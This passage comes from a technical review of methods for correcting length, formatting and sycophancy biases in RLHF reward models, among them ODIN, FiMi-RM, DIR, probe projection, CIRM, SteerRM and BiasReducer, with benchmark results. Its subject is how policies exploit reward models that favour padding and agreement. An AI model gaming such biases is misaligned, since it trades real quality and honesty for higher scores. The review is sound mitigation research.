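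The policies behaved roughly as intended. Starting from the Alpaca model, training with an ordinary reward model made responses 34% longer, while training with the main expert made them 14% longer. Training with the bias-only expert alone made them 33% longer, so that expert had clearly learned to reward length. People preferred the main expert's policy to the ordinary reward model's policy in 57.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

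Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the separation was far from complete. The main expert's correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 with one base model and from 0.28 to 0.22 with another. The bias-only expert also seems to have learned more than length, and whatever it learned about content is lost when the researchers discard it. In a test of different model sizes, the largest bias-only expert predicted annotators' choices in 66.7% of pairs, against 67.5% for the main expert.

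### Adding length back where the prompt calls for it

The most critical results on ODIN come from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025). Using Vicuna 7B and the WebGPT questions, the paper compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model and with length balancing in the style of Singhal and colleagues. The table also includes the paper's own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). Accuracy and failure rates are in percent.

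| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer chosen | Failures, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Both older methods lowered overall accuracy, and ODIN, like balancing, more than doubled the failure rate on what Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive data. This category contains every pair in which the chosen response was at least as long as the rejected one, whether or not the prompt needed a long answer. Some of the extra failures were inevitable, because the ordinary model had been getting many of these pairs right just by preferring length. The drop in overall accuracy is stronger evidence that the models lost something useful.

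On WebGPT, ODIN picked the longer response in 55% of the pairs where annotators preferred the longer one and 39% of the pairs where they did not. Overall, it picked the longer response slightly less than half the time, while annotators did so more than half the time. By the standard of human choices, ODIN therefore overcorrected for length on WebGPT, although it undercorrected on its own test data.

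Bu and colleagues argue that the right influence of length depends on the question. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants detail, in their view, whereas someone asking what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. ALBM keeps ODIN's two heads, with their correlation and orthogonality losses, and adds a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

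score = Q(response) + g(prompt) · L(response)

The ranking loss applies to this full score, and the first two heads each have their own ranking loss as well. No part of the score is discarded before the policy trains. Responses from ALBM's policy averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary reward model's policy and 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's response to the ordinary policy's in 37% of cases and preferred the ordinary policy's in 28%. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%.

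In four further tests on other data or base models, ALBM was always more accurate than ODIN but beat the ordinary reward model only once. ALBM's third head learns from the same labels, so it can't distinguish prompts on which people want length from prompts on which the longer responses happened to cover more. Padding should raise the score again wherever g is positive.

Explicit length requests leave less to guess. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, build training pairs out of them. Their method keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts:

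P(prompt A suits the response better than prompt B) = sigmoid(r(A, response) − r(B, response))

Suppose the chosen response to "Explain photosynthesis" has 120 words. It should score higher under that prompt than under "Explain photosynthesis in at most 50 words", because it exceeds the limit. If the rejected response has 80 words, it should score higher under "Explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words" than under the original prompt, because it meets the limit. The method creates one pair of each kind from every ordinary pair, without another language model, and trains the reward model on the new and original pairs together.

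Cai and colleagues had first tried teaching length instructions with the standard loss. The models learned the instructions quickly but overfitted to length and gave too little weight to quality. With the new pairs, their reward model outperformed ODIN and other debiasing methods. Policies trained with a related method gave shorter and better responses.

It is unclear why this would reduce length bias on prompts that state no length. In a simple reward model with a fixed bonus for length, the bonus cancels when both sides of a pair contain the same response, so the new pairs would leave it unchanged. Any improvement has to come from how a large network shares what it learns between the two tasks. Perhaps a model that has learned to use length to judge whether a response follows instructions is less likely to treat it as a sign of quality.

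### Fitting the curve between length and score

ODIN's correlation loss would miss the example at the start, where scores went from 1 to 3 and back to 1. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes a method, FiMi-RM, that can catch it. The method first trains an ordinary reward model r and lets it become biased. Then it trains a small network f that sees only the length of a response and tries to match the reward model's score. After that, the two take turns every eight steps:

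- f learns to maximize |corr(r, f(length))|
- r learns to minimize ranking loss + |corr(r, f(length))|

In the example, f would learn the values 1, 3 and 1 for the three lengths. Its correlation with the scores would then be 1, and the reward model would have to lose the pattern. If f could fit any curve, a correlation of zero would mean that the average score is the same at every length, although the spread of scores could still vary with length.

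The learned curves for f suggest that this flexibility is useful. Scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined slightly, so a single straight line would misestimate the bias in both ranges.

The researchers trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On the test set, annotators chose the longer response in 58% of pairs. The last column below is an estimate of how often each reward model chose the longer response, calculated from that share and the two accuracies. All figures are in percent.

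| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, longer chosen | Accuracy, shorter chosen | Picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 65 |
| | ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 63 |
| | FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 69 |
| | ODIN | 76.8 | 56.7 | 63 |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.1 | 66.4 | 54 |

FiMi-RM comes close to the annotators' 58% with Qwen and falls a little below it with Gemma, while ODIN stays above 58% with both. Overall accuracy barely changes under either method. For ODIN, this is a much better result than Bu and colleagues got on WebGPT, probably because WebGPT's labels are hard to predict from content, so a reward model trained on them has little else to use once it can't rely on length.

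The gains carried over when each reward model picked the best of eight drafts. With Qwen, FiMi-RM's picks had a length-controlled win rate of 72.6% against the starting model, compared with 71.4% for ODIN's and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model's. ODIN's picks were the shortest of the three, so brevity alone doesn't explain FiMi-RM's lead. With Gemma, the figures were 66.7%, 63.5% and 62.9%, in the same order.

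The researchers also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, then trained policies on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy using preference pairs without reinforcement learning. With Qwen, the policy trained on FiMi-RM's labels produced responses of 174 tokens and had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2%, compared with 254 tokens and 58.6% for the policy trained on the ordinary model's labels.

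### Matching the scores across lengths

Matching the whole distribution of scores across response lengths also removes differences in spread. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Reward Hacking* with a method they call causal reward modeling. They want an invariant score, one that would stay the same if only the response's length changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, and they consider it very hard to turn a 100-word response into its exact 50-word counterpart. They instead train the score to be statistically independent of length, a condition that any invariant score must meet.

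That step relies on their causal model, in which the part of a response that length doesn't influence is also statistically independent of length. The fact-counting judge described above violates this assumption. Even where the assumption holds, independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues say.

Their method sorts responses into bins by length and adds a penalty for every pair of bins:

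loss = ranking loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_n)

P_m is the distribution of the scores, or of the internal representations behind them, in bin m. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the squared difference between two bins' averages of a smooth function, chosen from a large family to make that difference as large as possible. With a suitable family, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

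A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Suppose annotators chose 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones, and a perfect judge gives every chosen response a 1 and every rejected one a 0. The judge's scores average 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones, so the first version penalizes it. The second version does not, because all responses within each group get the same score, whatever their length.

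For length, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca preference data and compared both versions with an ordinary reward model that had a length penalty. Their plots show that both versions gave policies with higher win rates at similar lengths, and that a larger λ moved shorter responses up the ranking. But that shift could also be a move towards overcorrection, and there is no way to tell without a human ranking of the same responses.

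The second version of the penalty reduced sycophancy much more than the first. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. They then drew 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The first version of the penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the second to 19.8%.

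In a test on film reviews, the training data linked positive reviews to a particular theme, such as the music. The second version reduced the resulting bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the theme fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. On restaurant reviews, the same method raised accuracy to almost 100%.

### Limiting mutual information

The newest of these methods is DIR (debiasing via information optimization), which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published in December 2025. They object that correlation losses capture only linear patterns, and that matching distributions with MMD can erase real differences between responses. DIR limits mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

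I(a; b) = average of ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

It is zero exactly when a and b are independent. DIR's objective is to maximize

I(verdict; prompt and responses) − λ · I(verdict; b)

where b is the biased attribute. For length, b records whether the chosen response is the longer one. Neither term is practical to compute, so the method replaces each with a bound. For the first, this turns out to be the ordinary ranking loss. For the second, Li and colleagues train a small classifier q to guess b from Δh, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model then minimizes

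ranking loss + λ · [average of ln q(b_i | Δh_i) − average of ln q(b_j | Δh_i)]

The first average inside the brackets uses each pair's true label, and the second uses labels from all the pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the bracketed expression equals ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.10. If the representations contain no information about length, the classifier can do no better than a probability of 0.5, and the expression equals zero. The classifier and the reward model train in turns, so the classifier keeps learning to detect whatever length signal remains.

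Comparing two responses to the same prompt improves on ODIN's pooled correlation because raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt doesn't help the reward model. A perfect judge would also pass this test, since it prefers the chosen response whether that response is longer or shorter, and b therefore can't be predicted from its verdicts. But b records only which response is longer, not by how much, and a two-layer classifier may miss information about length that a bigger one could find.

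Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, in which chosen responses are shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs still scored longer responses higher on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers conclude that reward models learn a "longer is better" rule from standard training even without an explicit preference for length in the data.

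There are other possible explanations. A few very long rejected responses could raise the average even if the longer response won most pairs. And in the Skywork sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators tended to choose the structured response. RM-Bench's Markdown versions are its longest, so a reward model that had learned to give structured responses higher scores would appear to be rewarding length there.

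DIR lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest of the methods tested but still a long way from zero. Li and colleagues then trained policies with each reward model and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and code:

| Reward used | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
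| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

DIR has the best average with both starting models, but only part of that can be due to length. With Llama 3.1, about three-quarters of its gain over the baseline comes from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The ordinary Skywork reward model also reached 49.0 there. The result on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, is more relevant. DIR's policy won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline while averaging 679 tokens instead of 754. ALBM's policy averaged 722.

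InfoRM, an earlier method by Miao and colleagues, also draws on information theory but doesn't require anyone to identify the biased feature. It aims to remove irrelevant features by compressing the reward model's whole representation, keeping as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the labels. Li and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't target the biased feature, and that length takes little information to encode and helps predict the labels, so the compressed representation could easily retain it.

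InfoRM did better against sycophancy. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 40% of the training pairs, and the response with the phrase was the preferred one in 70% of those pairs. They then tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase at the start of the worse response. The ordinary model picked the better response in 82.6% of cases, InfoRM in 87.2% and DIR in 88.6%. InfoRM therefore achieved most of DIR's improvement without being told which feature to ignore.

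To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues added a small number of deliberately biased pairs to 71,600 pairs of ordinary responses. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold beat an identical one without bold, and in 1.4% a list beat the same content in plain form. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists in 92.5%. This shows that a few biased pairs are enough to create a preference, but the rates are a poor measure of its strength, because even a tiny bonus decides the verdict when two responses have the same content.

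DIR reduced the rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. An earlier method that penalizes the correlation between score and format did equally well (50.5% and 53.0%), as did deleting the bad pairs (49.0% and 52.5%). But DIR was more accurate than the correlation method on three of RewardBench's four parts, and more accurate than deletion on all four. Deleting about 2% of the pairs lowered accuracy by four to eight points, a surprisingly large drop, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

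## Correcting a reward model after it has been trained

Many developers use a reward model that another group trained and released, and they may lack the data or computing time to retrain it. They can still correct it. The simplest corrections adjust the scores. Others change the hidden states (the lists of numbers a network computes as it reads a response) or the reward head, which turns the last hidden state into a score.

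### A fixed price per character

The length penalty charges every response for its length:

corrected score = r(x) − α · |x|

Here |x| is the number of characters in response x, and α is the penalty per character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, describe this length penalty as widely used and set α to 0.001, so a response loses one point for every 1,000 characters.

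How much one point matters depends on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, according to figures in *One Bias After Another*, chosen responses score an average of 10.7 points higher than rejected ones with one Skywork reward model, but 2.8 points higher with one from the Allen Institute for AI. A one-point penalty for an extra 1,000 characters is therefore about a tenth of the average gap with the first model and more than a third with the second.

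The usual price can easily be too high. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, had a 2-billion-parameter reward model called GRM score five responses to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The winner was the longer of the two in 54.9% of pairs. With the penalty, that fell to 25.7%, so a slight lean towards long responses became a strong lean towards short ones. (The effect of a length penalty during training comes up in the discussion of training against corrected judges.)

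### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang and colleagues estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = quality(x) + bias(|x|)

The method estimates the bias at a given length by fitting a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the most weight to the closest lengths. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve. Further rounds of fitting give less weight to scores far from the curve, so a few odd scores don't distort it. The method then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

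Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters score 2 on average and those of about 2,000 characters score 3. A long response that scores 3.4 beats a short one that scores 2.7. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the long response with 0.4 and the short one with 0.7, so the short one wins.

The method needs no human labels and no access to the model's internals, and it can process 300,000 scored responses in 30 seconds on one CPU. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. Strongly biased models gained more than weakly biased ones. Huang and colleagues also applied it to Markdown formatting bias and to GPT-4's pairwise verdicts.

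Its main weakness is that it assumes true quality is, on average, the same at every length. This is a more flexible form of the zero-correlation target, and it fails in the same way when longer responses really are better.

RM-Bench is a favorable test in this respect, because its right and wrong answers come in the same three styles. Shinoda and colleagues ran both corrections on it, using GRM and another reward model called FsfairX. Accuracy is in percent, and the gap between easy and hard is in points:

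| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| | Fitted curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| | Fitted curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

The fitted curve works well for GRM, where it almost closes the gap and lowers normal accuracy by 1.3 points. For FsfairX, it overcorrects, and the resulting judge favors the plainer style.

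A possible reason is that the curve is too steep because, like a pooled correlation, it also reflects differences between prompts. The discussion of training against corrected judges covers a later re-test of calibration under best-of-N selection.

### Removing a direction from the hidden state

A score correction can use only what someone can measure from the text. The hidden state contains much more, and the reward head combines it in a simple way:

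r = w · h + b

The vector h is the last hidden state, w contains the reward head's weights, and b is a constant. If verbosity corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, a developer can remove that direction without changing the rest.

A linear probe finds such a direction. The version in *One Bias After Another* takes the average hidden state of verbose responses, subtracts the average for concise ones, and scales the result to length 1. Call this vector p. The correction removes the part of every hidden state that lies along p:

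h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, nothing along p remains.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first reflecting padding and the second content, and the reward weights are (1, 1). A padded response at (3, 2) scores 5 and beats a better response at (0.5, 3), which scores 3.5. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 2) and (0, 3), so the padded response now scores 2 and the better one scores 3.

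The same operation works on a reward model that penalizes length. If the weights were (−1, 1), removing the first axis would remove the penalty. A developer therefore doesn't need to know whether the model rewards or penalizes length.

The result does depend on the examples used to build the probe. Suppose the verbose examples also had better content, so the probe points along (0.8, 0.6). Removing this direction has the same effect as changing the reward weights to

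w′ = w − (w · p) p = (1, 1) − 1.4 · (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

The model has lost most of its weight on content and now penalizes padding. The verbose and concise examples should therefore be equally good.

### Old and new reward models on school mathematics

*One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026) tried this on five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was the older DeBERTa model.

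The school mathematics test mentioned earlier uses problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length. The probe is the average difference between these verbose rewrites and the concise originals.

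The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, in percent, before and after the researchers removed the probe direction:

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
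| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa rewards verbosity, whereas all four newer models penalize it, so a fixed length penalty would make them worse on this test.

The probe worked best on the AllenAI model, where it cut the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers from 25.0 points to 6.4 without lowering accuracy on concise ones. For DeBERTa, the gap disappeared because accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to about chance. DeBERTa had reached 83.7% by choosing the longer answer and could never tell right from wrong here, so removing the length bias could not make it accurate.

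On the Llama-based Skywork model, the change was too small to be statistically significant, even though a simple classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly from the model's hidden states. After the researchers removed the direction the classifier relied on, a new classifier did little better than guessing. A direction can therefore indicate whether an answer is verbose without being the reason for its lower score.

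Some of the lower scores may also be deserved. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context, so the longer versions contain more than padding, and an 8-billion-parameter model can make mistakes when it expands a solution.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Among the newer models, the AllenAI model lost the most, 1.9 points. The researchers considered any loss below five points acceptable, which is a generous threshold because only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

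On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, because removing the model's penalty on verbosity raised the scores of long responses. A designer aiming for zero correlation would have counted the increase as a failure, even though the model had become much better at recognizing correct verbose answers.

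### Biases that resist a linear repair

The same method largely removed a bias against hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After they removed the hedging direction, the change was less than four points for every model. But the method overcorrected slightly. On mathematics questions it could answer, the Llama-based Skywork model had always correctly scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one. After the correction, it did so only 59.9% of the time.

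Fully removing a reward model's direction for stated confidence isn't always best. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct and incorrect answers and measured how well the level a model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. For the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based one, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. The Llama-based model had apparently been using stated confidence sensibly, so deleting the direction discarded real information.

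Sycophancy was hard to correct. In this test, the user suggests an answer, and the reward model should favor agreement only if the suggestion is right. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the five models favored agreement with a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction often reduced useful agreement as well. The AllenAI model did especially badly on mathematics. Among questions it would otherwise have got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer in 96.3% of cases before the change and 27.6% afterwards. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

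One possible explanation comes from the hidden states, where a linear classifier had trouble separating agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, and random guessing would score 0.5. If both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, removing that direction can't remove only the agreement with wrong suggestions.

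The researchers also class a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant to linear repair, though the evidence for this is weaker. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one pairing. A classifier could detect style only moderately well, but removing one direction lowered its AUC to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as the AUC for length.

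### Fixing selected neurons at their median

A probe on the last hidden state operates after the network has mixed form and content. Shinoda and colleagues propose Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), which instead works on individual neurons throughout the network. It covers five features that a program can compute: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, and bold markers, and the share of words that also appear in the prompt.

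For each feature, CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively, across 500 examples from RewardBench. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activity of these neurons with their median over those examples. If A and B are two responses and m* stands for the fixed values, the comparison becomes

r(A, m*) − r(B, m*)

Fixing the neurons that track length and formatting is meant to show how the two scores would differ if the responses had the same length, the same amount of bold type and so on. The result depends on choosing the right neurons. A neuron that responds to the number of facts will also correlate with length, but fixing it would remove information about content.

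In the researchers' example, a user asks why leaves change color in autumn. One response is long, uses bold type and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. FsfairX scored the long response slightly higher than the short one (−3.031 versus −3.047). With CIRM, the short response scored higher (−3.063 versus −3.125).

The benchmark results are much less impressive. On RM-Bench, the gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and rose from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. CIRM avoids the loss of easy accuracy seen with the penalty and the fitted curve, which Shinoda and colleagues count as a strength, but it does so mainly by changing very little. Some loss of easy accuracy is normal when a model relies less on style, as with patterning.

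The number of neurons may partly explain this. A search over settings chose 21,500 neurons for GRM, or 1.7% of the total, but only 1,900 for FsfairX, or less than 0.1%. With GRM, CIRM lowered the share of pairs in which the longer response won from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share won by the response with more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. With FsfairX, neither share fell.

Shinoda and colleagues trained two policies on each reward model's labels, and correcting the labels with CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The gains with FsfairX were 1.7 and 2.4 points, even though CIRM had barely reduced the bias in that model's labels. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

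### Switching off the response to Markdown

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so fixing one can have side effects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all latents at zero. A typical loss is

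loss = ‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σ |latents|

Because only a few latents are active at a time, each often represents something recognizable, such as bold type.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents. To find the latents that respond to Markdown, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They scored each latent by how much more active it was on the Markdown version, divided by how much that difference varied between pairs. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring latents to zero and gives the reconstructed hidden state to the rest of the reward model.

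Most of the identified latents are in the network's first few layers, where CIRM's neurons also tend to be. One latent responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. The early location makes sense because detecting an asterisk takes far fewer layers than assessing an argument.

The published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on the base model and reconstruct the hidden states of reward models well only in the first ten layers. Even there, reconstruction alone changed the reward by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, so the method alters scores slightly before it removes anything.

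SteerRM raised average accuracy across six reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on easy comparisons and by one point on normal ones. The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. Much of the remaining gap may come from length, because SteerRM targets only Markdown and the benchmark's richer styles are also longer.

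Sun and colleagues also tried using the ten latents found in a Skywork model to correct other reward models. This table shows two of the results, in percent:

| Reward model | Latents set to zero | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | None | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| | Its own | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 |
| | Skywork's | 72.7 | 72.6 | 67.9 |
| Tulu 3 | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| | Its own | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
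| | Skywork's | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

URM did better with Skywork's latents than with its own, leaving a gap of only 4.8 points. For Tulu 3, the same latents reversed the bias and lowered normal accuracy by more than ten points. Reward models with the same base can share latents but use them differently, so a developer has to test a correction taken from another model.

The researchers conclude that an SAE is necessary, because a simpler method brought average accuracy close to chance. That failure is evidence against subtracting a constant vector in several layers, but not against simple linear methods in general. The method took the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain responses and subtracted it at each of the chosen layers. It therefore subtracted the same vector from every response, including those without any Markdown, whereas a projection removes only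 as much of the direction as each response contains. *One Bias After Another* used a projection at the last layer and lost little accuracy.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only the reward head. Their method, BiasReducer, prepares a separate correction for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then selects which corrections to apply to a new dataset.

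To represent the attributes, the researchers train their own version of an SAE on 53,678 Skywork preference pairs and reserve one latent for each attribute. They train each latent to track its attribute using measurements such as the difference in word count. For most attributes, they also use rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute to set which direction of the latent means more. Another latent captures changes common to all rewrites, such as corrected typos. Reber and colleagues handled these side effects by rewriting twice.

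The method then finds the direction C in which hidden states vary along with an attribute's latent, and changes the reward weights:

w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

With λ = 1, the new score is uncorrelated with the latent on the source data. The method tries values of λ up to 2 and selects the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out Skywork pairs by more than two points.

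For a new dataset, BiasReducer needs only the responses, their hidden states and the original scores. It ranks the attributes twice, by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each correction would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. The main version combines up to four corrections. With 100 example pairs from each part of JudgeBiasBench, the attribute it ranked first was the same as with all the data in 89% of trials.

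The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, in percent. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on data made with the RRM method:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven biases | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

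These are large gains for a change to a single layer, but the tests can't distinguish a good correction from an overcorrection. Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs of responses on Chatbot Arena in which people had voted for the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much Markdown. A program that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The other two benchmarks have a similar weakness, because the worse response also has the more attractive style in their examples.

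This is a practical concern because BiasReducer used λ = 1.5 to correct one Skywork model for length on Arena-StyleConflict. In the two-number example, that value would change the weights from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 1), so the judge would penalize length half as much as it used to reward it. A response at (3, 3.5) is both longer and better than one at (0.5, 3). It wins by 3.5 to 3 with λ = 1 but loses by 2 to 2.75 with λ = 1.5. Arena-StyleConflict contains no such pair. With only one correction per dataset, this Skywork model gained 4.0 points on the benchmark at λ = 1 and 16.4 points at the strength BiasReducer chose.

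The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but perhaps not much against an excessive length penalty. Chosen Skywork responses tend to be shorter, so a judge could penalize length heavily and still agree with most of the labels.

Tests with policies are more reassuring. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with the original version of one of the reward models and, separately, with the corrected version. The policy's responses averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model, and 285 with the corrected one. Claude Sonnet 5, instructed to ignore length and formatting, rated the responses 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the corrected model. With a Llama policy, the ratings were almost equal, but the corrected model led to responses that were 27 words shorter and less often needlessly verbose. A severe overcorrection would probably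 have made the responses much shorter than they were before training. But each test used only 100 prompts and a single reward model.

The attribute names are also approximate. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, yet the sycophancy correction ranked highest on it for the same Skywork model. The latents have an average correlation of 0.55 with the attributes they are supposed to track, so a correction labelled "sycophancy" may reduce several things at once.

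### What each method needs in advance

All of these methods require someone to name the surface feature. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | What a developer must supply | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The direction and size of the bias | Scores |
| Fitted curve | A measure of the feature and a batch of scored responses | Scores |
| Linear probe | Equally good responses with more and less of the feature | Last hidden state |
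| CIRM | A measure of each feature and 500 labelled examples | Neurons throughout the network |
| SteerRM | Pairs that differ only in the feature, and an SAE for the base model | Early hidden states |
| BiasReducer | Seven attributes, rewrites, about 67,000 labelled pairs and responses from the new dataset | Reward head |

The penalty and the fitted curve are the only options when a judge is accessed through a paid service that returns just scores. If the hidden states are available, the linear probe is probably the best method to try first, because it works in both directions and needs only a modest set of examples. However, its success on mathematics depended on answers whose correctness was known, and equally good pairs are harder to make for open-ended requests.

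None of these inputs measures how much of the feature people want. Setting α or λ to 1 aims for a judge that ignores the feature, which isn't always the right target. A developer could instead adjust the strength of the correction until the judge's skew rate matches the annotators' rate.

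## Judges that are warned, check themselves or reason first

An LLM judge writes text, so a designer can change how it reaches a verdict without access to its scores or hidden states. Suppose a judge must choose between two answers to "What is 17 × 6?" One is a plain "102". The other has a heading, three numbered steps and the wrong result, 112. A designer can add four steps:

1. A warning in the prompt, for example that good formatting doesn't make an answer correct.
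2. Reasoning before the verdict, so that the judge works out the product and then chooses.
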